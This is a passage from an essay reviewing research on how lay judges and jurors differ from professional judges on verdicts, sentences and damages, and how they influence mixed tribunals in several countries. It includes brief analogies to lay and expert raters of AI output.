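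The threshold account fits less well with what judges and jurors say when asked directly about standards of proof. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a study by Rita James Simon and Linda Mahan, who asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. Judges said 89% and jurors 79%, which should make jurors readier to convict. For the lower standard of proof in civil cases, judges said 61% and jurors 77%, which should make jurors harder on injured people who sue. Actual juries are neither readier to convict than judges nor harder on injured people who sue. The probabilities people give for a standard of proof are probably a poor guide to how they apply it, and the study's sample of jurors was small.

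On balance, the threshold account has better support than the liberation hypothesis, because the gap persists under several measures of the evidence. But the two are compatible, and Kalven and Zeisel themselves listed the jury's stricter view of reasonable doubt among their explanations.

### Complicated trials

There is little sign that judges and juries disagree more often in difficult cases, as they should if jurors misunderstood those cases. In the four courts, they agreed in 76% of trials where the judge rated the evidence low in complexity and 81% where the judge rated it medium. By the jurors' own ratings, they agreed in 84% of simple trials and 75% of medium ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Complicated law also made little difference, with agreement in 78% of trials where the judge found the law simple and 72% where the judge found it hard.

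Kalven and Zeisel had reached the same conclusion for civil trials. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that they found judges and juries agreed as often in difficult cases as in easy ones, and that judges rarely considered a jury's verdict unreasonable.

But judges rated the evidence as highly complex in only 13 criminal trials, and they agreed with the jury in seven of them. Drug charges were the most common kind in the four courts. A fraud trial with months of accounting evidence might well go differently, and these data can't rule that out.

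### Punishment

*Revising Images of Public Punitiveness* (Diamond, 1990) found that London's lay magistrates were slightly more lenient than the professional magistrates who did the same work. Diamond had expected the opposite, because 64% of people in England said in a 1981 Gallup poll that the courts gave sentences that were too short.

Diamond compared lay and professional magistrates in three ways. In interviews, 36 lay and 16 professional magistrates passed sentence in simulated cases. Observers with three weeks of training sat in court in the first half of 1981 and recorded cases, including 910 before lay magistrates. Court files supplied a further 855 cases of theft and burglary. When comparing real sentences, Diamond allowed for differences in the offence, the offender's record and personal circumstances, and, in the observed cases, whether the offender showed remorse.

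Lay magistrates were slightly milder than professional judges in burglary and assault cases, particularly when the offender had been drunk, and none of the methods showed them to be harsher. The methods make up for each other's weaknesses. The real cases might have differed in ways that nobody recorded, whereas everyone judged the same simulated cases, though without real consequences.

Lay magistrates' sentences were not clearly less predictable than those of professionals. In theft cases, the recorded characteristics of the case explained 20% of the variation in professional sentences and 10% of the variation in lay ones. In burglary cases, they explained 14% for professionals and 22% for lay magistrates.

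The reason lay magistrates were milder is less certain. Legal training may matter, since the eight lay magistrates in the interviews who had legal qualifications fell between the other lay magistrates and the professionals, but eight people are too few to show much. Lay magistrates also sat in twos and threes, whereas professionals sat alone. Newspapers could blame a professional magistrate by name for a soft sentence, but they attributed a lay panel's sentence to unnamed "magistrates". Hans and colleagues explain the difference mainly by lay magistrates' attention to the individual offender and lesser concern with controlling crime.

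London's magistrates were trained volunteers, mostly middle-class, and not a sample of the public, but most evidence from mixed tribunals also suggests that lay judges are more lenient than professionals. Diamond cites a study of 257 cases in Poland, where lay judges were the more lenient side in 70%, and Hans and colleagues report that lay members in the Argentine province of Córdoba also tend towards leniency when the bench divides. In Hungary, however, lay judges seem to have been harsher than the professionals, perhaps because they were older and more conservative than lay judges elsewhere.

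The polls and the sentencing studies conflict less than they seem to. Stalans and Diamond (1990), in *Formation and Change in Lay Evaluations of Criminal Sentencing*, found that most lay people called judges too lenient on burglars, yet the sentences they preferred were below the legal minimum for burglary of a home. They apparently imagined that the usual burglar was worse than the one they had to sentence. In England and Wales, *Public opinion towards the lay magistracy and the sentencing council guidelines* reports an experiment within a survey of 1,004 people, in which those who were told how sentencing works recommended milder sentences.

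A developer who surveys people about how strict a chatbot should be could run into the same problem. People might demand strict rules but object to few of the answers those rules would block. The court research doesn't show that this happens with AI, but a developer could easily check by asking the same people how strict the rules should be and whether they object to specific answers.

### Money

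General damages compensate an injured person for non-financial harm, such as pain or disfigurement. The law gives almost no guidance on how much to award. In *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, Roselle Wissler, Allen Hart and Michael Saks compared awards by lay people, judges and lawyers, including lawyers who mainly represented defendants in such claims.

According to Vidmar's (2011) summary of the results in *The Psychology of Trial Judging*, lay people generally awarded more than judges, and their awards varied more. They also tended to see the injuries as more severe. But both groups assessed the characteristics of the injuries in similar ways, and their judgements of severity were highly predictable. Most of the inconsistency arose when people converted severity into dollar amounts.

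Jurors and judges may differ on damages because a dollar scale has no upper limit. Judges and lawyers may know what courts awarded for similar injuries in earlier cases, while a juror has to invent a figure. Showing jurors a range of past awards might therefore narrow the gap more than replacing the jurors would.

Both the damages study and the conviction thresholds suggest that two groups can judge cases alike and still set different thresholds or award different amounts. If this carries over to AI, lay raters and expert reviewers will agree more often on which of two answers is worse than on whether either is bad enough to block. Preference data include only the comparison, so they could hide disagreement about what is acceptable.

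### Sexual offences

Rape trials have raised more doubts about juries than most other trials. Critics in England, Scotland, France and Norway worry that jurors believe "rape myths", such as the idea that a woman who did not physically resist must have consented. They point out that rape prosecutions end in conviction less often than prosecutions for other violent crimes.

The low conviction rate is weak evidence of prejudice among jurors, because many rape trials depend on one person's word against another's, and a judge might acquit in the same cases. Hans and colleagues cite work by Cheryl Thomas (2020) that disputes the claim that today's English juries are biased against people who say they were raped. They add that the debate rarely includes measurements of how professional judges respond to the same charges and complainants. Without those measurements, even proof that jurors are prejudiced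 would not show that judges should replace them.

Farrell and Givelber describe an American study from the 1980s in which Barbara Reskin and Christy Visher used data on 38 sexual assault trials. They recorded whether jurors found the defendant attractive, disapproved of the victim's morals or thought the victim partly responsible. Evidence such as injuries or a recovered weapon mattered most, and jurors' sentiments influenced verdicts only in the closest cases. The liberation hypothesis predicts this pattern, although here the sentiments could also work against the victim. The study had no judges' verdicts for comparison.

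In an experiment reported in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave judges a case that included an alleged rape victim's sexual history, which the law barred them from considering. The judges had difficulty disregarding it.

### Are judges immune to the errors of lay people?

Experiments suggest that legal training often doesn't protect people from common errors of judgement, so a lay decision that differs from the judge's isn't necessarily a mistake.

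Landsman and Rakos (1994), in *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information*, had judges and lay people decide the same hypothetical lawsuit over a product. One group learned legally inadmissible facts, another learned them but was told to disregard them, and a control group never saw them. According to Vidmar, the inadmissible facts affected the decisions of both judges and lay people, and the instruction did not help judges or lay people disregard them.

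Wistrich and colleagues tested whether judges could ignore several kinds of forbidden information. Besides the sexual history, judges struggled to ignore a demand made in settlement talks, a confidential conversation between lawyer and client, a plaintiff's old convictions, and information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. Some of these judges had just ruled the information inadmissible themselves. Judges could ignore a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer, and they could decide whether the police had good grounds for a search without being swayed by what the police found.

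These experiments had no lay comparison group, so they show that judges are fallible, but not that they are as fallible as jurors. Juries still have an advantage, because jurors may never learn that excluded evidence exists, while a judge usually has to see the evidence to exclude it and must then rely on self-control to ignore it.

Judges can also be influenced when they set damages. In another experiment, which Vidmar describes, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked judges to set compensation for an injury. Half of them first ruled on whether the claim exceeded the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. Most ruled that it did, but this half awarded significantly less than the judges who had not considered the question. The $75,000 had served as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it.

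The gap between judges' and juries' conviction rates was wider for black defendants than for others. Farrell and Givelber's percentages for the four courts imply that judges would have convicted 87% of black defendants and 74% of the others, while juries convicted 71% and 69%. In Jotwell, a reviewer of their later book calls this kind of difference puzzling and notes that it could reflect racial bias or some other factor. The raw figures do not adjust for the strength of the evidence or the type of charge, but they make it hard to assume that prejudice is mainly a lay problem.

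Experts' knowledge is also usually limited to their own field. In a survey of 400 American state judges about the tests for admitting scientific evidence, only 5% could explain what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and 4% clearly understood error rates. A judge is close to a lay person on such questions, just as a doctor is when reviewing a chatbot's legal advice.

Vidmar warns that experiments may exaggerate all these biases. Participants read a page or two in which the fact they must ignore stands out, while in a real trial it is one of many facts and both sides present arguments. Experiments may exaggerate jurors' biases for the same reason, so this warning is no reason to trust judges more than jurors.

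| Question | How lay people differ from judges | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, medium evidence | Juries acquit more often | Fairly strong for the United States, but local exceptions exist |
| Guilt, weak evidence | Depends on who rates the evidence | Weak, fewer than 30 trials |
| Guilt, complicated trials | Little extra disagreement | Moderate for ordinary trials, very weak for highly complex ones |
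| Sentence | Lay magistrates slightly milder | Moderate, from three methods in one city around 1980, with a possible exception in Hungary |
| General damages | Lay awards higher and more variable | Moderate, from real trials and a direct comparison |
| Guilt in sexual offences | Unknown | Weak, since few studies measure judges' responses |
| Ignoring forbidden information | Both often fail | Moderate for judges alone, weak for the comparison with lay people |

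## What happens when lay and professional judges deliberate together?

American juries and judges, who decide separately, reach different verdicts in about a fifth of trials. In mixed tribunals, studies from several countries find that lay judges rarely oppose the professional openly. German lay judges seem to affect sentences more than findings of guilt. It is harder to establish why open disagreement is rare. Many cases are clear, and in others the professional may have better arguments or prevail because of rank.

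### How standing turns into influence

Status characteristics theory, from sociology, tries to explain why some group members talk more and get their way more often even when the rules make everyone equal. In *Ears of the Deaf*, Kutnjak Ivković (2015) applied it to mixed tribunals and compared it with earlier findings.

The theory covers groups whose members share a task and have to consider each other's contributions. Suppose a professional judge, a bus driver and a shop manager must decide whether a man committed a string of thefts. They can't know in advance whose contributions will help most, so they look for clues.

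In the theory, clues about ability at the task itself, such as legal training, are specific status characteristics. Clues that people associate with competence in general, such as education and occupation, are diffuse status characteristics. The professional judge has the advantage in both.

Four assumptions explain how these differences lead to unequal influence. First, a difference matters when it is salient, for example because it visibly sets members apart. Second, members treat a salient difference as relevant to the task unless something shows that it is irrelevant, which is called the burden of proof assumption. Third, they combine all such differences into one overall expectation of how much each person can contribute. Fourth, these expectations shape behaviour, so the person expected to contribute most gets more chances to speak, uses more of them, receives more approval for the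 same remark and gives way less often.

If nobody asks a lay judge, such as a bus driver, any questions, that judge says little. The silence then looks like a lack of ideas, which can seem to justify not asking.

A simpler explanation than status characteristics theory is that lay judges defer because the professional knows more. Both explanations predict deference on a point of law, but they differ when the bench has to decide whether a hesitant witness was lying. A law degree doesn't help much with that, and a bus driver who hears fare dodgers' excuses every day may be better at it. If lay judges deferred only to superior knowledge, they should not defer here. According to status characteristics theory, they will still tend to, because nothing has shown the group that legal training is irrelevant.

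### The Croatian surveys

Kutnjak Ivković had used the theory in a study of Croatian criminal courts. In 1993, detailed questionnaires about mixed tribunals and lay judges' contributions to them went to 56 professional judges, 175 lay judges, 40 state attorneys and 102 other attorneys in two regions. Attorneys do not sit in on deliberations, so they could report first-hand only on what lay judges did during hearings.

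Respondents thought that lay judges from big cities disagreed with professional judges more than lay judges from small towns did. The theory can explain this if the lay judges in cities were closer to the professionals in education and occupation. But lay judges in small towns may also be more likely to know the professionals personally, and may keep quiet for that reason.

The theory implies that remarks by lay judges count for less when professionals expect little of them. Hans (2008), in *Jury Systems Around the World*, reports a Croatian result that fits. Judges and attorneys who approved of mixed tribunals reported more frequent questions from lay judges, and rated those questions as more important, than their more sceptical colleagues did. Hans concludes that lay participation depends critically on judges' support. Supportive judges may encourage questions, but some judges may have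 come to like the system because they sat with good lay members, and people who dislike it may forget the useful questions they heard.

The practical advice from the Croatian research was to narrow the gap in education and occupational prestige between lay and professional judges, and to remind professional judges that lay contributions matter. This advice rests more on the theory than on the data, since a single survey of perceptions can't show that lay judges would speak more if the gap were narrower.

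### How often German lay judges change the result

A few years after *The American Jury*, Zeisel and the legal scholar Gerhard Casper carried out a related study in Germany. *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (Casper and Zeisel, 1972) relied mainly on presiding judges' answers to questions about their experiences with lay judges. According to Hans and colleagues, the study found that lay judges rarely influenced verdicts on guilt but had some influence on sentences.

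Casper later described the findings more favourably, writing that German lay judges exercise independent judgement and bring the community's values and experience into court. Machura quotes and endorses this passage. Lay judges can think independently and still rarely influence the decision on guilt, because they may reach the same view as the judge on their own. But a presiding judge can't reliably report disagreement that nobody voiced, and may also forget being persuaded by a lay judge.

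Lay judges' own accounts also suggest that disagreement is rare. Machura cites a study by Andreas Glöckner and Sara Landsberg in which 67 lay judges from criminal courts said they would have favoured a different opinion from the professionals' in only 4% to 5% of cases.

The difference between this and the 22% of trials in which Kalven and Zeisel found that judge and jury disagreed isn't good evidence of deference, because the German cases are easier. Weak charges seldom reach trial in Germany, and courts there, like those in South Korea, also try defendants who confess. In the United States, most such cases end in a plea bargain. German lay judges also resemble the professionals more than a random sample of citizens would, since they tend to be middle-class, well educated and in their fifties or sixties.

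Machura's surveys at first seem to show that lay judges have much more influence. In 1996 and 1997, 151 lay judges at the lower criminal court in Bochum and 417 in Frankfurt answered questionnaires. More than 70% said that at least some cases would have ended differently without lay judges. In the 2000 survey of administrative courts, about half said so.

These answers are consistent with very little influence per case. Suppose a lay judge sits six days a year for five years and hears two cases a day, which makes 60 cases. If lay participation changes the result in only 2% of cases, the probability that this lay judge has seen it happen at least once is

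1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 70%

Formal votes would reveal more, but German benches seldom hold them. The members usually talk until they seem to agree, and many leave thinking the decision is roughly what they had in mind all along. Machura warns that asking who outvoted whom may therefore miss part of what happens. For example, if a lay judge remarks early on that a year in prison seems harsh, the bench might settle on ten months without anyone being outvoted or, perhaps, remembering a disagreement.

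### One against two

Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*, looked at the common German bench of one professional and two lay judges. The two lay judges can outvote the professional, but Rennig reports that they have almost no chance of prevailing unless they agree when deliberation starts. The evidence for this is anecdotal, because deliberations are secret.

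Lay judges' small influence is partly a result of how votes are counted, and would occur even if nobody deferred to anyone. Suppose each of two lay judges initially disagrees with the professional in 5% of cases, and that when one disagrees, the other does too half the time. At least one lay judge then disagrees in 7.5% of cases, but both disagree in only 2.5%. If lone dissenters never win, lay judges can change the result in at most a third of the cases in which at least one of them disagrees.

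Rennig also reports that a professional judge who stands alone against both lay judges has a good chance of convincing one of them, whereas a lay judge who stands alone is more likely to be persuaded than to persuade anyone else. Numbers cannot explain this difference, since one person faces two in both situations. It must come from who that person is. The reason could be the professional's standing, or their legal knowledge and years of practice at arguing about cases.

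When lay judges outvote a professional judge, their decision may still be overturned. The professional usually has to write the reasons for the judgment, and can write them so badly that an appeal succeeds. Machura mentions judges who put obvious mistakes into the written version, or who make their disagreement plain when they announce the result. Nobody knows how often this happens, and Rennig calls for research on it.

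### Which lay judges prevail?

Machura used the survey of 301 administrative lay judges to analyse how several factors together affected whether they had managed to uphold a different opinion against a professional. Reading the case file helped, as did voicing different opinions more often, having a presiding judge who gave them enough opportunity to state their views, and feeling accepted by the professionals. Lay judges also reported more influence when the courts' decisions usually met their expectations, which Machura takes to mean that strongly divergent ideas fared worse.

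Lay judges' gender, formal education and years of service made no significant difference to how often they prevailed, and younger lay judges prevailed more often than older ones. These results fit poorly with status characteristics theory, because education and gender are standard examples of diffuse status characteristics, and one would expect age and experience to add to a person's standing in court. The theory may still hold if the status gap between any lay judge and a professional is so wide that differences among lay judges hardly matter. In that case, the Croatian advice to choose lay judges with more education looks less promising.

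As with the Croatian finding about supportive judges, the direction of causation in the finding about acceptance is unclear. A friendly presiding judge may make lay judges more effective, or lay judges may feel more accepted because they have just won an argument.

Machura also measured how readily people accepted authority, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's concept of power distance. In Frankfurt, lay judges who accepted authority readily took part less in deliberations. They were also more satisfied with their past service and slightly more inclined to praise their cooperation with the presiding judge. In Bochum this trait made no significant difference, and Machura does not consider it a major influence overall. Still, about 80% of lay judges in Machura's studies were very or quite satisfied with their role, and the Frankfurt result suggests that some of them may have been satisfied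 because they never had to argue.

Lay judges may also speak up more when something seems unjust to them. In the administrative courts, they voiced a different opinion more often if they thought that a party had been treated unfairly or that the likely result was unjust. Machura emphasizes this finding in the conclusion, but it did not appear in the earlier study of criminal courts, so it needs more support.

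### What keeps lay judges quiet

Lay judges in German criminal courts seldom ask questions, partly because it is hard to know what is worth asking without having seen the file. The administrative lay judges in Machura's survey were free to read the file, and 61% had done so before the hearing, during it or both. More than a third still took part without reading it, so a right of access doesn't by itself put lay and professional judges on an equal footing.

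Time pressure also makes it harder for lay judges to contribute. A presiding judge with a long list of cases has little reason to invite a discussion that may change nothing. Professional judges at Frankfurt's criminal court, the busiest in Germany, were more likely to focus on finishing cases quickly than those in Bochum, where the atmosphere was friendlier to lay judges.

The quickest way to finish a case is a deal between the court, the prosecution and the defence. Lay judges are entitled to reject the deal, but if they first hear of it after everyone else has agreed, they would have to undo it in a case they hardly know. In 2014 Germany's highest criminal court began systematically overturning judgments based on deals. Machura expects this to strengthen lay judges as a side effect, because more will happen at trial.

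During deliberation, professional judges can use arguments that lay judges cannot check. A study of Austrian lay judges found that professionals may win over a dissenter by citing the courts' usual practice, which only the professionals know. They can also warn that a higher court will see the case differently. One German lay judge told Machura that lay members often ask how courts have decided similar cases, and that the presiding judge can control the decision through the answer.

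Such an argument offers a reason but also relies on the professional's rank. The usual sentence for a third burglary is relevant, so a lay judge who changes position on hearing it has not simply given in. But a lay judge who can't look it up has to take the professional's word for it. If this carries over to AI, lay members of a joint panel would be in the same position when an expert reviewer assures them that doctors always give a certain warning. They could judge the argument better if they could see the medical guideline.

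Hierarchy can silence even people who know the law. On larger benches, junior professional judges also ask few questions, and an authoritarian presiding judge may silence them along with the lay members. Junior judges have had the same legal education as the presiding judge, so ignorance of the law can't be the reason. Unlike lay judges, however, they depend on the presiding judge for their careers, so they may keep quiet out of prudence rather than because they think the presiding judge knows better.

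Courts also do little to prepare lay judges to take an active part. Introductory seminars tend to be short, and some judges use them mainly to explain what behaviour would get a lay judge disqualified. One lay judge wrote, "We hear little about our rights."

### China and Hungary

Chinese lay judges have an additional reason to stay quiet, because the court they sit on also controls their position. In *Double Whammy*, Xin He reports on a month in 2012 at a district court in Shaanxi province. The plan was to observe lay judges in trials and deliberations, but they rarely spoke in trials and few deliberations took place, so interviews became the main source. Those interviewed were all eleven lay judges who came to the court that month, eight professional judges, and the official who ran the lay judge programme. Telephone interviews with judges from eleven other provinces and cities served to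 check whether the court was unusual.

Xin He concludes that the lay judges were little more than lackeys and had almost no part in decisions. Like lay judges elsewhere, they knew less law than the professionals and did not control the procedure. But the court also effectively appointed them, decided when to call them and determined what they gained from serving. The state held the professional judges responsible for the outcome, so they had good reason not to share decisions with lay judges, who would not have to answer for them.

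According to Xin He, lay judges have the least influence where they sit with professionals under an authoritarian government. Having lay people deliberate separately does not solve the problem, because such a government can weaken an independent jury in other ways. Russia, for example, has limited the cases that juries may hear, and its higher courts can easily overturn their verdicts.

A Chinese reform offers a rough test of whether better-educated lay judges would speak up more. *China's Lay Participation in the Justice System* (Wang and Fukurai, 2015) describes how some courts had used pensioners and unemployed people as almost full-time lay judges, whom critics called puppets. A law that took effect in 2005 required lay judges to have a college diploma, told courts to assign them to cases at random and made local governments responsible for funding them. Seven years later, Xin He still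 found lay judges who hardly took part, in a court so short of money that it often cut their budget. This is one court in a poor region, and there is no comparable measurement from before the reform, but it suggests that education does little to increase participation while the court still controls lay judges.

Hungary could provide a cleaner test of political control, because its government changed while the relevant rules on lay judges did not. In *Empirical Research into the Relationships between Professional and Lay Judges*, Badó, Feleky and Lőrinczi (2018) expected, in line with status characteristics theory, that an informal hierarchy would discourage lay judges from taking part despite their equal rights. They also expected lay judges to take part more in a democracy than they had in Kálmán Kulcsár's study from the communist period. An increase would support Xin He's argument, although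 half a century of rising education could also explain it.

### What a unanimous bench can hide

The Argentine province of Córdoba has included lay people in criminal trials since 2004 and gives them an unusually large majority. Eight lay members sit with three professional judges, and the presiding judge votes only if the other ten are equally divided. María Inés Bergoglio studied the final votes and found that more than three-quarters of verdicts were unanimous. Hans and colleagues say it is unclear whether the professionals influenced the lay members properly or improperly.

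Ten people who each judged doubtful evidence on their own would rarely all agree. Even if each independently had a 95% chance of favouring conviction, all ten would do so in only 0.95^10 ≈ 60% of trials. But members of a bench hear the same evidence. If three-quarters of the trials were so clear that any reasonable person would reach the same verdict, that would be enough to explain the Córdoba figure. The final votes alone don't show how many members started with a different opinion.

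American jurors deliberate without a professional judge, but their questionnaire answers show that members of a group can privately disagree with its verdict. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2008) used questionnaires from 367 of the trials in the four-court study, in which jurors said what their verdict would have been if the decision had been theirs alone. Many juries had at least one member whose private verdict differed from the jury's, though the percentage depends on how one defines the jury's verdict.

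| The juror's own verdict compared with | Juries with at least one dissenter |
|---|---|
| The overall result across all charges | 38% |
| The verdict on the first charge | 46% |
| The jury's final vote | 54% |

Waters and Hans rely mainly on the most cautious figure, 38%, which covers all juries, including hung ones. Juries hung in about 9% of trials in the four courts. Even if every hung jury had a dissenter, roughly 29% of all juries, or nearly a third of those that reached a verdict, returned one that at least one member would not have reached alone.

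The proportion of individual jurors who dissented may be far smaller, since the table counts a jury if even one of its twelve members did. If 4% of jurors privately and independently disagreed, about 39% of juries would include at least one of them. That 4% is close to the 4% to 5% of cases in which Glöckner and Landsberg's lay judges would have preferred a different opinion. The comparison is loose, because dissenters probably cluster in close cases, which would make the true share of dissenting jurors higher. But it suggests that German lay judges need not be hiding much more disagreement than American jurors do.

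Jurors go along with results they would not have chosen, even though no judge is in the room. Some may dislike dissenting, and others may want to go home. A lay judge who disagrees may stay silent for the same reasons, and not necessarily out of awe of the professional judge.

The jurors' answers can also be read more favourably. Waters and Hans point out that some jurors may have understood the question to mean their opinion before the deliberation. A difference between that opinion and the verdict would then be a sign of persuasion. In this study, 24% of jurors said they had changed their minds during the deliberation, and 20% had not leaned towards either side before it began. When the first vote was closely split, 80% of juries still reached a verdict.

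Asking lay judges what they privately think would not settle the matter either. A lay judge may sincerely believe the verdict only because a professional judge proposed it, and that is still deference. To distinguish deference from persuasion, researchers would have to know what lay judges thought before they heard the professional, and then vary who presents an argument while keeping the argument the same. If lay judges change their minds more often when a professional judge presents it, the professional's standing has an effect of its own.

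Actual courts only approximate such an experiment. The best approximation is Rennig's observation that a lone professional wins people over more often than a lone lay judge does. This suggests that standing or expertise has an effect, but it doesn't show which. The silence of junior judges suggests that rank matters even between people with the same education. But if verdicts vary with which lay judges sit, as research on Swedish courts has found, lay members must have some influence that records of open dissent don't capture.

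Easy cases probably explain most of the agreement in German courts. Deference is more likely to matter in the few cases where a lay judge starts with a different view, which are also the cases where a second perspective could be useful. We can learn almost nothing about these cases from an overall agreement rate. A better measure would be how often the bench adopts the lay judge's initial view rather than the professional's when the two differ.

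## Does it matter which lay people are chosen?

In Gothenburg, Sweden, the choice of lay judges affects the outcome in certain kinds of cases, so lay judges there do not always follow the professional judge. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) found that defendants with Arabic-sounding names fared worse when the bench included a member of the far-right Sweden Democrats. The backgrounds of people who rate AI output also affect their ratings, but explain only a small part of why raters disagree.

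### Gothenburg's near-random benches

When a crime can lead to prison, a Swedish district court sits with one professional judge and three lay judges. Political parties nominate the lay judges for four-year terms, in proportion to each party's local representation. All four votes count equally, and the court records any dissent.

Comparing benches with and without a Sweden Democrat is informative only if both hear similar cases. In Gothenburg, court staff give lay judges their dates long in advance, form them into groups of three and send the groups to courtrooms in numerical order. Lay judges learn which case they have only when they arrive. However, the staff balance the groups by gender and party and look for experienced members for murder and rape trials, so Anwar and colleagues tested whether the features of a case predicted who sat on it. Only two of 40 tests were significant at the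 5% level, the number expected by chance.

The data cover 956 cases of violent crime and threats from 2009 to 2012. Each defendant in each case counts as one observation, for a total of 1,152. The analysis of convictions leaves out defendants who fully admitted guilt.

Almost every bench had a member from one of the large centrist parties, so the study concentrates on the smaller parties further from the centre. A member of the Left Party, which is feminist and far-left, was on the bench in 20% of observations, and a Sweden Democrat in 9%. In a national survey, Sweden Democrat supporters were 24 percentage points more likely than Social Democrats to want harsher prison sentences, and Left Party supporters were 15 points less likely. Even so, having a Sweden Democrat on the bench made no measurable difference to the overall conviction rate. Anwar and colleagues found effects only in particular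 kinds of cases.

| Member on the bench | Kind of case | Change in share of charges ending in conviction | How much larger the effect is than in other cases (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden Democrat | Defendant has an Arabic-sounding name | +17 points (significant at 5%) | 26 points (6 to 46) |
| Left Party | At least one female victim | +14 points (significant at 1%) | 15 points (4 to 26) |
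| Sweden Democrat | Defendant under 21 | +16 points (significant at 1%) | 24 points (9 to 39) |

The paper gives significance levels but no standard errors for the changes in the third column. The intervals in the last column, calculated from the standard errors it does publish, show how imprecise the estimates are. The first estimate is the least certain. Sweden Democrats sat in only 101 observations, and 22% of all defendants had Arabic-sounding names, so it probably rests on little more than 20 defendants. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, and it fits Linna Martén's study of Swedish asylum appeals, which found that courts rejected more appeals when a Sweden Democrat sat.

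In a later draft, Anwar and colleagues point out that they had no measure of how strong the evidence was, so they cannot tell which lay judges came closer to the right verdict. Left Party members may convict too readily when the victim is a woman, or other lay judges may give such cases too little weight. Either way, the outcome depended partly on which lay judges the defendant happened to get.

### Changing the result without open dissent

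Only 8% of observations contain any recorded dissent, and only 4% contain a dissent about the verdict, so it may seem odd that one of the bench's four members could raise convictions by 14 or 17 percentage points.

If the professional judge and one lay judge want to convict and a second lay judge wants to acquit, the remaining lay judge decides the case, because a conviction takes three votes. A Sweden Democrat in that seat might convict where a Social Democrat would have acquitted, without changing anyone else's mind. But the outvoted lay judge should then be recorded as dissenting. If this were the whole explanation, at least 17% of the cases with a Sweden Democrat and an Arabic-named defendant would contain a dissent. Unless open dissent was far more common in those cases than elsewhere, some judges on the losing side must have joined the majority.

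They may have done so because a colleague persuaded them. Or they may have shown dissent aversion, which means voting with the majority to avoid open disagreement when one's vote would not change the result. A lone dissenter has reasons to give in, since the judge has to write a summary of the dissent and the lay judges may have to work together again.

Anwar and colleagues first checked whether the same lay judge voted differently depending on who else sat on the panel. In cases with a female victim, lay judges voted to convict on 13 percentage points more of the charges when they sat with a Left Party member (standard error 4 points). Inexperienced lay judges seemed the most susceptible. These results show that other panel members influenced lay judges' votes, but not whether the lay judges were persuaded or wanted to avoid dissenting.

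To separate the two, they simulated a court in which lay judges do not influence each other:

1. They estimated how likely each lay judge was to vote for conviction, given that person's party and other characteristics and the features of the case, with the effect of colleagues removed.
2. They drew each lay judge's vote at random according to that probability. The three votes in a case shared a common random component, because all three lay judges had heard the same evidence.
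3. They added the professional judge's actual vote and counted three votes for conviction as a guilty verdict.
4. They repeated this 500 times and compared the simulated verdicts with the real ones.

In the simulated court, about 20% of cases had a split vote, five times the real share. Yet the party effects shrank only slightly. Having a Left Party member on the bench raised the chance of at least one conviction in cases with a female victim by 14.2 points in reality and 11.6 points in the simulation. Having a Sweden Democrat on the bench raised it in cases with an Arabic-named defendant by 23.0 points in reality and 21.7 points in the simulation. Most of the effect on verdicts therefore came from these members' own votes rather than their influence on others.

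Anwar and colleagues used a second simulation to estimate how much of the influence on fellow judges' votes dissent aversion could explain. They took the split verdicts from the first simulation and switched the losing votes in four out of five of them, which made unanimity as common as in the real court. The simulated judges did not persuade each other, but most dissenters joined the majority. In cases with a female victim, sitting with a Left Party member still appeared to influence lay judges' votes by 10.5 points, compared with 14.3 in the real votes. So dissent aversion could explain up to about three-quarters of that influence, and persuasion must explain at least a quarter. For Sweden Democrats, dissent aversion could explain practically all of the influence.

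These are minimum figures for persuasion, because the simulation attributes all the extra unanimity to dissent aversion, even though verdicts also become unanimous when a colleague convinces a lay judge. The method also has to infer what lay judges would have thought alone from votes they cast after deliberating, which is a weakness. The later draft replaced the simulation with a different calculation, which put the minimum at 15% to 30% of the main effects. In the 2019 published version, Anwar and colleagues still conclude that some of the changes of opinion were genuine and affected verdicts.

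The Gothenburg results weaken the case for calling lay judges passive because they seldom dissent. The professional judge dissented in about 3% of observations, which happens only when the lay judges have prevailed. But Swedish lay judges outnumber the professional three to one, and the study covers only violent crimes and threats. It also doesn't measure deference to the presiding judge, which may still be common in cases where the lay judges' political party makes no difference.

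Lay judges can also influence verdicts without improving them. The Gothenburg lay judges brought in values that many voters share, but for a defendant with an Arabic-sounding name, this meant the verdict depended partly on the luck of which lay judges heard the case.

### Drawing lots, nominating and volunteering

Swedish parties nominate lay judges so that the pool reflects how people voted, but a balanced pool doesn't produce balanced benches. After the 2010 election, the Sweden Democrats held about 4% of the seats on Gothenburg's council. If they had 4% of the lay judges and the court drew groups of three at random, the share of benches with at least one Sweden Democrat would be

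1 − 0.96³ ≈ 12%

The other 88% would have none. With twelve lay members, 39% would have at least one, and each member would have less weight in the decision.

Party nomination also fails to produce a balanced mix of ages. *Let Me Be the Judge* (Eriksson and Vernby, 2022) cites a 2020 survey in which 47% of Swedish lay judges were 65 or older, compared with 25% of the population. Only 18% were under 45, compared with 44% of the population, and the share born abroad was half that of the population. Men and women were about equal in number. Lay judges don't have to belong to a party, but 95% did in 2015.

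Eriksson and Vernby tested whether parties turn away people from groups that are underrepresented among lay judges. In April 2019 they emailed local party branches across Sweden, posing as citizens who wanted to become lay judges. They varied the sender's name and age at random, and half the senders said they had long sympathised with the party. Of the 1,981 emails that arrived, 42% got a reply. Claiming sympathy made almost no difference to the reply rate. An Arabic-sounding name lowered it by about four points, which could be chance. Senders aged 35 got more replies than those aged 25, but 65-year-olds had no clear advantage.

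So the parties' first response doesn't explain why lay judges are so old. Young people may rarely apply, or parties may prefer older candidates when they make the final choice, a stage the experiment did not test. A government campaign between 2016 and 2019 tried to attract younger people and people outside the parties, but it seems to have had little effect on age. The share of lay judges aged 65 or over was 43% in 2013 and 47% in 2020.

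Nomination can also leave a lay judge dependent on a political party. The Swedish lay judges' magazine Nämndemannen (2023) reported that a senior party figure apparently thought two lay judges had "judged wrongly" and held a "coaching" conversation with them. The magazine asked what would happen if lay judges no longer dared to dissent or reach decisions their parties disliked.

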